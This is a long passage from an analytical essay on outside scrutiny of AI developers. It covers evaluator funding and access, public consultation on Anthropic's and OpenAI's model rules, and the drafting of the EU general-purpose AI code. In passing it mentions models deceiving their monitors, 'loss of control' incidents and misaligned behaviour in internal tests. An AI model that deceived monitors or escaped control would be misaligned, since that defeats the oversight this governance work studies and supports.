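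Non-profit evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR says it is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free use of their models. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted personal donations, and none came from the companies themselves.

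Transluce allows funders no editorial control and bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. It had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment. These rules address the most direct conflicts, but an organisation that receives nearly a third of its revenue from one company's employees still has a reason to consider how they would react to a harsh report. Transluce could also be biased against OpenAI, because it gets far more money from a competitor's staff than from OpenAI's.

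Anthropic's stock market listing may increase this dependence, because employees who can sell their shares have more money to give away. A levy on all large developers, similar to the levy that funds the Legal Services Board, would be safer if an independent body distributed the money.

Evaluators face pressure over access as well as money. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged this after the Hugging Face investigation. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that, when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from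 inviting outsiders after future incidents.

An evaluator's concern about losing access is understandable, because a report that leads every company to refuse access could leave the public knowing less. But even a donation-funded evaluator can soften a report to protect its access. Unless law or the industry's planned standards authority determines who evaluates each company, a company can replace a severe evaluator with a milder one.

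### When states require outside review

State laws may eventually require some outside review. Illinois has an audit requirement that applies to AI developers from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI verifiers and auditors in 2026.

A duty of this kind does not guarantee a demanding audit. That depends on who picks the auditor, what records the auditor can see and what standard the company has to meet. Cotra doubts that verification is the most urgent need, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to confirm or disprove. An auditor could confirm that a developer had kept every promise in a loosely worded framework without learning much about how dangerous the developer's AI is. An audit would also be a poor replacement for embedded evaluators, who can follow a problem that no rule anticipated.

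State authorities also have powers that invited evaluators lack. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. In a lawsuit, a state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over internal messages, whereas Apollo cannot read OpenAI's Slack. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after the harm. The state could use evaluators' published findings to decide where to look, which gives a company another reason to keep those findings brief.

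### Roles for ethicists, lawyers, civil society and lay people

The organisations that have entered Anthropic and OpenAI are all technical evaluators or specialists in a particular danger. Neither company has announced a place for an ethicist, a civil society organisation or a lay member. Even the Forum, which wants a range of viewpoints, asks that each embedded organisation have deep technical expertise.

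People from other fields support embedded evaluation. The letter's signatories include Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas; the philosopher Seth Lazar; Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI; and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology. They signed as individuals, so their organisations have not endorsed the letter. They joined the demand for evaluators to have access but did not gain access themselves.

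Much of the work requires technical expertise. A lay person could not search training records for signs that a model had deceived its monitors, and someone without experience might miss a serious problem or raise a false alarm. That is a good reason not to give every interested group access to a company's internal systems, but several tasks do not require a machine learning researcher.

Lawyers could help most with the contracts, by defining confidential information narrowly, setting deadlines for redactions, and protecting employees who answer evaluators' questions. They could also check whether the company was using legal privilege to hide ordinary business records. Anthropic excludes privileged material from METR's access, and a technical evaluator is poorly placed to judge whether a document is privileged.

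Ethicists could examine the value judgements behind a technical conclusion. METR and Anthropic agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but deciding whether a low risk is acceptable means weighing the benefits of taking it against the interests of people who never agreed to it. An ethicist could set out the competing answers and make the evaluators state which they had assumed.

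Civil society organisations could help choose what the evaluators investigate. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A consumer group might instead ask what the company knows about users who become dependent on its chatbot, while a trade union might ask about its private forecasts of job losses. These groups could submit questions without needing to see the records, and the company and its evaluators could publish which ones they accepted and why they rejected the others.

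Lay members could help decide disputes over redactions. At present, METR can object to a redaction in public, but Anthropic decides whether the passage stays out. The two could refer the dispute to a panel of a lawyer, a security specialist and a lay member, all chosen by an outside body and bound to secrecy. The panel would read the missing passage, hear Anthropic's reason for removing it and rule within, say, two weeks.

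The lay member would need the security specialist's advice on whether a detail was dangerous. But much of the panel's work would resemble what lay members already do on British medical tribunals, where they compare evidence with published rules. For example, if the company claimed that a sentence revealed its network design, but the sentence described a manager's decision to ignore a warning, the lay member could see without technical training that the company's reason did not apply.

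## Public input into the rules for how models behave

Lay people have most directly influenced the codes for how models should behave, which are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents cover questions such as when a model should refuse a request and how it should discuss politics. Both companies have consulted about 1,000 people at a time on such rules, but neither includes lay people among its internal evaluators or has let the public decide what goes into a product.

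### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly by a method called Constitutional AI. The model checks its draft answers against written principles and revises the answers, so the company does not rely solely on people's ratings (Fortune, 2026). Because the principles are ordinary sentences, anyone can read them, and a company can replace one list with another.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment in which members of the public wrote the rules for a model's behavior. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company could not do so. They also excluded anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family,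 because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

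The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. They kept those with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's.

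### The consensus formula

A simple majority vote would have let the larger of two camps choose every principle. To prevent this, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups by how they had voted. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement *s*, the researchers then estimated the share of each group that would agree, and multiplied the shares:

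GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

More groups would mean more terms to multiply. The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has no one who agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees.

Suppose that group A has 700 people and group B has 300, and that they vote on two invented statements:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Consensus score |
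|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should warn users before describing violence" | 98% (686 people) | 70% (210 people) | 89.6% | 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 |
| "The AI should admit when it is unsure" | 85% (595 people) | 88% (264 people) | 85.9% | 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.748 |

The statement about violence has 37 more supporters, but the one about uncertainty scores higher because few people in either group oppose it. In the real experiment the effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the statement about uncertainty would have entered the constitution. The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which set the cut-off.

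With two groups, a cut-off of 0.723 requires about 85% agreement in each. But whether a statement passes also depends on how many groups the software finds. If it had found four, a statement with 85% agreement in each would have scored 0.52 and failed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, argues that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula only partly addresses this objection, because it protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form their own group. If the members of a small religion objected to one principle but otherwise voted like everyone else, the software would spread them across both groups, and their objection would barely lower the score.

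### What the public's principles changed

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour, while Anthropic's did the opposite.

The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. It was also more willing to answer some questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

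Human raters slightly preferred Anthropic's model to the public's on harmlessness. They would choose it about 53% of the time, a gap of 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Answers from the public's model also resembled Americans' political opinions slightly less than Anthropic's did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had apparently asked for an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their politics.

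Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model obeyed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is where many of the hardest questions arise. For example, a person can support both honesty and kindness without saying which should take priority when a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the constitution the public had written for an experimental model.

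### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs programme, which funded experiments by 10 outside teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). The teams found that opinions often shifted, that selecting participants introduced bias, and that views on polarising subjects were hard to combine.

In 2025 OpenAI ran its own exercise, which it described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language. Without reading the Model Spec, each person looked at between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

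OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is approximate, and it also depends on how GPT-5 interpreted rules that OpenAI admits can be read in different ways.

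A researcher and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) and OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), two summaries of the results, describe what happened to three of the public's wishes:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted: the new wording allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics |
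| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work |

The adopted change mostly clarified an existing OpenAI rule, since the old wording also allowed general political persuasion. OpenAI has not reversed its refusal, and still prohibits campaigns from using its products to write individualised or segmented messages for distribution.

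The deferral lasted only seven weeks before Sam Altman announced an adult mode. OpenAI's well-being council opposed the mode, and the company later shelved it. Many members of the public had supported something that all the expert advisers rejected. But participants had judged each answer in isolation, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had not weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot, the council's main concerns. Some might have changed their minds if they had heard the council's evidence.

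OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final amendments expressed what they had meant. It listed this among the exercise's limitations, along with the concern that so many automated steps may keep people from accepting the process as legitimate.

In January 2026, OpenAI released more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned participants' comments into lists of what a good answer to each request should include or avoid. The full version of each list keeps conflicting views, while the short version usually keeps the four most popular points that are compatible with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the model to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the short list includes neither view.

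To test the lists, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers. Individual participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the lists a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lists predicted the group's combined ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right. A company could use the lists to see where its model departs from public opinion, but the project did not itself change the Model Spec.

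### Forums where people deliberate

Participants in these exercises voted or gave opinions individually. People in a deliberative forum first learn about the subject and discuss it, much as the residents on Cambridge's review board did in 1976. Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, held a citizens' jury on decisions made by algorithms. Meta worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, on assemblies about climate misinformation.

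Meta has also held forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, including one in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. Other technology companies have since joined the lab's work. The lab surveys a sample of people, gives them balanced briefing material, has them talk in small groups and question experts, and then surveys them again to measure how far the information and discussion changed their views.

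This method would have suited OpenAI's question about erotica, because participants could have heard from a psychologist and from adults who resented the restriction before they answered. But it costs more per participant than an online survey, and the company is just as free to ignore the result.

### Whom Anthropic consulted on Claude's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, because the company believes Claude will then cope better with new situations. *Claude's Constitution* credits several Claude models as co-authors and thanks "external reviewers" collectively on the opening page.

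Anthropic says it asked people from different fields and traditions for comments on the values in its constitution. Those conversations grew into a wider programme, which the company describes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. The first round involved scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic planned to speak to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions later. The post doesn't name the participants or identify any passage of the constitution that changed in response to comments.

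It does describe one experiment that came out of the discussions. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before a consequential action. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests.

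Anthropic hasn't published the full results and doesn't yet know how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from pausing to think. Still, this is an unusually specific example of outside ethicists influencing technical work. It suggests that they may contribute more by proposing ideas to test than by commenting on a draft.

The new constitution may also be harder for the public to write. Researchers assembled the 2023 list from separate statements that people had voted on, but they cannot assemble a long, connected argument that way. A panel could still comment on a draft or decide particular disputed cases.

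### Obstacles inside the companies

The best evidence on why companies seldom involve the public is in *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three outside experts.

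Most of the interviewees thought public participation was good, but few could describe a project they had run. One reason was that a company has to build relationships with people before it needs anything from them, and many AI staff have no training in this kind of work. Responsibility was also spread across teams that often did not know what the others had tried, and employees got little reward for organising public participation.

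Some interviewees feared exploiting the people they consulted. One employee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described colleagues treating a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Interviewees also saw little reason to publish what they did, since doing so might reveal commercial information or attract criticism.

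General-purpose models made participation harder, because people can more easily give their views on a specific product than on a system with thousands of uses. One interviewee had organised a broad public discussion of AI's benefits and harms, but their colleagues did not consider it useful. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

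The sample was small, and the researchers recruited many interviewees because of their interest in the subject. That bias probably makes the findings more convincing, since people with less interest would be unlikely to know of more projects. A bigger limitation is that most of the interviews took place before or just after the launch of ChatGPT, and before either Anthropic's or OpenAI's experiments.

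*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a later survey of research on AI and blockchains, also finds that the large companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. It relies on published work rather than new interviews. The experiments since 2023 have removed some of the obstacles, but participants still lack decision-making power. OpenAI made the discussion concrete by giving participants specific answers to compare, and both companies' researchers published their data.

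### Participation for show

Critics use the term "participation washing" for consultations that improve a company's image without giving anyone influence. They often refer to a ladder of participation devised by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning. Forms of manipulation are at the bottom, consultation is in the middle, and citizen control is at the top. Groves and colleagues put surveys among the forms of non-participation and citizens' juries among those that give people real power.

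By that standard, OpenAI's exercise ranks near the bottom. The company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which amendments to accept. Collective Constitutional AI gave participants more power, because a published formula determined which statements went into the constitution, but that constitution applied only to a research model.

One reply is that somebody's preferences always shape a model, and an open process at least makes them visible. Companies usually train models on ratings from paid workers, whose values the public never sees. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training AI on explicit ideals, says such models reflect "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample". It also questions whether public approval makes a rule right, since majorities have often supported discrimination. A company can therefore have good reasons to reject a popular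 proposal. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages is a plausible example. The company disclosed the refusal and its reasons, so outsiders can judge them.

That reply works only if companies disclose every refusal. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to update models as public values change, warns that an appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative results. The danger is greatest when a company says that 1,000 people took part but doesn't say how it chose the questions.

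### Who counts as the public

Claude and ChatGPT have users in many countries, but the participants in Anthropic's experiment were all American. OpenAI's exercise covered more countries but excluded people who could not read English. Anthropic's experiment also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, although AI systems may help decide whether they get jobs or loans. A company that consults only its users can miss harm to other people.

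Choosing participants by lot could help. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes how to do this for the people whose ratings train a model, using quotas to make the panel resemble the population. But it acknowledges that demographic categories are imperfect proxies for values. Two women of the same age and income, for example, may disagree on what a chatbot should say about abortion.

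No sample can settle whose views should count. Parents, adult users and people who fear that someone will use their image all have a claim to be heard on a rule about sexual content. A company could reasonably use different panels for different rules, provided it explained each choice. Huang and colleagues did not claim that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

### Why the public has not been asked about risk

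None of these exercises dealt with how dangerous a model may be before its developer stops work, or whether a particular model was safe enough to release. Huang and colleagues said that their method did not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and worried that it might distract people from them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends on who takes part at each stage and which decisions they can influence, as well as on how their preferences are combined.

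Some of the reasons are practical. Anyone can compare two chatbot answers in a few minutes, while judging a biological risk takes specialist evidence, some of which a company cannot safely show to 1,000 strangers. Companies also have to make release decisions quickly. But a company writes its risk thresholds months in advance and publishes them, so neither secrecy nor haste explains why the public has no part in setting them. Cambridge's residents reached a careful decision on a technical risk once they had enough time and help.

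The companies' incentives probably matter more. Changing a sentence about political content costs OpenAI little, whereas a stricter threshold could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Even for the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt the public's proposed changes to higher-ranking rules, especially rules that users and outside developers cannot override.

A company might also dislike what the public says. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development until safeguards were in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Poll respondents may not have considered what they would lose from a pause, but that is a reason to let them deliberate rather than exclude them.

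A panel could deal with the part of a threshold that depends on values. Suppose specialists estimated that a model would help millions of people with medical questions but raise the yearly chance of a serious poisoning attack from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The panel could question the specialists, then say whether it would accept that risk and what protection it would want first. Specialists can't yet make such estimates with much confidence, but executives face the same uncertainty when they set thresholds now, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

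No developer has tried using public input to set the rules for how its models behave. The nearest equivalent is the EU's consultation with civil society groups and others on risk rules for its code on general-purpose AI.

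## The drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the largest attempt so far to involve outsiders in writing rules for AI developers. From September 2024 to July 2025, about 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and other participants commented on drafts. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and the developers had more opportunities than anyone else to persuade them.

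### The Code's legal position

The Code is a form of co-regulation, in which a public authority approves or enforces rules drafted with the industry. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes broad duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the Code describes in detail how to meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all these companies. The chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has this risk. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies.

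Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses must prove that its own methods are good enough. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code is backed by law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

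The Act treats developers as the main participants in drafting. Its Article 56, reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allows the Commission's AI Office to invite all model providers to help draw up a code. Civil society organisations, academics and independent experts "may support the process". The Commission was generous to admit hundreds of other organisations, since the Act did not guarantee them a particular role.

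### Who could speak and who saw the text

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September 2024, and participants then joined four working groups of about 300 members each. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote every draft themselves.

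Working group members could answer polls during meetings, submit questions through an online form, and comment on each draft in a questionnaire. They could also apply for one of ten speaking slots per meeting, enough for about one member in 30.

Model providers had all these opportunities and also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first workshop took place before any draft existed, as the European Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. In the final months, a few leading American companies also had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a civil society organisation that took part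 in the drafting.

| Stage | All participants | Model providers only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | A written public consultation | A workshop with the chairs |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Meetings from 18 November, then written comments | Further workshops |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Meetings and written comments | Further workshops |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Meetings, and written comments until 30 March | Further workshops |
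| Final months, to 10 July 2025 | No new draft to comment on | Private meetings and sight of the text, for a few American companies |

Civil society groups also had one workshop of their own, after the third draft.

### Complaints about privileged access

The most detailed criticism came from two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half the organisations invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations were excluded from these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, never received the promised minutes.

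In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but most of them had little chance to speak. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said that they could react to a speaker only with emojis. The AI Office usually took the ten questions with the most votes, and sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones.

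The arrangements also made it hard for like-minded participants to find one another. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up after the meetings.

Civil society groups repeatedly asked for a workshop with the chairs. Van der Geest said that when they finally got one, they learned that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws states that they were never invited to a workshop, which contradicts her account.

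Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and member states. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that took part, gave a better defence. He thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission had included civil society without having to and had given the developers direct access in return.

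The chairs also had good reason to ask developers whether a proposed test was practical. Companies may be reluctant to discuss such details in front of 300 people, but in the provider workshops they were already talking in front of their competitors. The AI Office could have published a summary of the companies' requests, without trade secrets, so that other participants could reply.

Campaigners also complained about the consultants who helped run the process. The Commission had hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, which prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the Centre had several large technology companies as paying members. An expert on conflicts of interest told the campaigners that these ties were not illegal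 but could be a political problem. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. They had not shown that a consultant distorted anyone's comments, but participants had no way to check the summaries.

### Short deadlines and small staffs

The timetable would have favoured large companies even if everyone had had equal access. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning, and participants had 19 days to comment. They sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council complained privately to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that the procedure was rushed.

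Many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow all four working groups, while a large technology company could divide the work among its policy staff. According to MediaLaws, the schedule also disadvantaged people who could not give up full working days, including disabled people and single mothers.

The Commission could have reduced this burden by paying participants who had no employer to cover their time, as British medical tribunals pay their lay members. It could also have given small organisations a grant to hire a shared lawyer or technical adviser. Neither would have helped much without longer deadlines, because an adviser also needs time to read the draft.

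The burden made some organisations question whether to continue. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out. One civil society representative feared that staying would let the Commission claim their approval, but that leaving would produce an even weaker code.

Others were less critical. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts. It describes its contribution as significant in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) concluded that the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, although participants told them it became much less transparent around the time of the third draft.

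### What happened to fundamental rights

The fiercest dispute over the safety chapter was about which risks a developer must examine. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and it lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects that count. Discrimination is more clearly a harm to fundamental rights than a risk specific to the most capable models, because weaker models can discriminate too.

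The first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to broaden this risk and drop the words "large-scale". It argued that they gave theoretical catastrophes too much weight compared with bias, for which there was already serious evidence.

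In the second draft, the drafters split the risks into a mandatory list and a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration", which included other threats to fundamental rights. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the weaker list, and the drafters moved it in the third draft. Torchio and Goodger date the move to the second draft, but the two companies are unlikely to have requested a change that the drafters had already made.

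The chairs gave three reasons for the third draft's approach, which a joint letter from civil society participants, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), tried to answer:

| The chairs' reason | The letter's reply |
|---|---|
| Companies could comply more easily if the Code built on their existing safety frameworks | All but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully |
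| Harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model | The Act makes model developers responsible as well, and training choices affect these risks |
| Systemic risks must come from a model's advanced capabilities | The Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent |

The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office. They also warned that making these risks optional would weaken outside testing, because evaluators would examine only the risks the developer had selected.

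Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act took their side and wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that the capability test decides which models the rules cover, and that the developer of a covered model must assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including those to fundamental rights.

The final Code gave the critics part of what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, requires every developer to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material, and then decide which of these are systemic.

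Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the hierarchy of risks, but much of it survives in this procedure. If a new model gives job applicants with foreign names lower scores, its developer must consider discrimination. But the developer might conclude that older models do the same and that the risk is therefore not specific to advanced capabilities. It could then describe to the AI Office how it had identified the risks and assess discrimination no further. It would still have to assess whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, whatever it concluded about older models.

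The rights groups did gain a separate requirement that developers report actual harm. If a developer learns that its model has led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it must normally tell the AI Office within 15 days. The AI Office could therefore still learn of a bias that the developer chose not to test for, but only after it had harmed someone.

No one can say how much of the final wording is due to civil society, since the politicians' letter made a similar argument and the chairs redrafted the text in private. The two groups probably made a stronger case together than either would have alone, because campaigners knew the drafts well and the politicians could say with authority what Parliament had meant.

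### The duty to use external evaluators

The AI Act does not require outsiders to test a model, but the first draft of the Code asked companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. The think tank interface described this as arguably the most contentious measure in the whole process. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that, after the third draft, industry bodies still called the outside assessments "burdensome".

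The drafters kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with conditions. A developer must test a model for each systemic risk and also have qualified outside evaluators do so. The evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer must be unable to control their conclusions. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe" to an existing one, which broadly means that it scores no higher on relevant tests and poses no materially new danger. The existing model can be one that was released before the Code was published, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. This exception should cover many minor releases but few of the most advanced models, because companies usually advertise those as more capable than their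 predecessors.

The other exception applies if a company searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it can still release the model. Since the company decides who is qualified, it could set its standards so high that nobody meets them, though it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

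Evaluators' access is another weak point. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of a suitable period for most tests, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the Code took effect but before the Commission could enforce it.

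The rules that apply after release are more generous to outside evaluators. Companies must give some of them free access to the model and to a version with fewer safeguards if one exists. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who meet certain conditions, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 working days. That is better protection than Anthropic gives its lowest tier of evaluators, who need its approval to publish.

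A company must finish its assessment before selling the model, but it need not give the AI Office the full report until release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later, which limits what the office can do with the results. The chairs removed a commitment to protect whistleblowers, according to Torchio and Goodger. The final text lists not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities only as one example of a healthy company culture. The chairs blamed gaps in the law and urged the AI Office to create a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

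### Signatures as a bargaining tool

Developers had leverage that no other participant had, because the Code would look like a failure if they refused to sign. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Google cast doubt on its participation. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

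Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission should not have been so worried. The AI Act lets it make an approved code generally valid across the EU without the companies' signatures, or write common rules itself if a code is late or inadequate. Companies that want to sell in Europe must obey the Act either way. The argument is legally sound, but the Commission would have had to write or defend those rules without the companies' cooperation and against US government opposition.

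Most Western developers eventually signed the code. AI for Less Suffering, quoting the Commission's website, lists Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The chairs of the safety chapter said in their statement on the final text that they had taken in feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, industry groups found the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies. Industry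 had far more access than civil society, so complaints from both sides do not prove that the compromise was fair.

The difference in access continued after the drafting ended. The signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. The working groups closed on the day of publication with a letter of thanks that reported more than 1,600 responses to the three drafts and is reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs recommended a review about every two years with input from independent experts and others, but said it need not be as thorough as the original process.

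### Whether companies' own frameworks have changed

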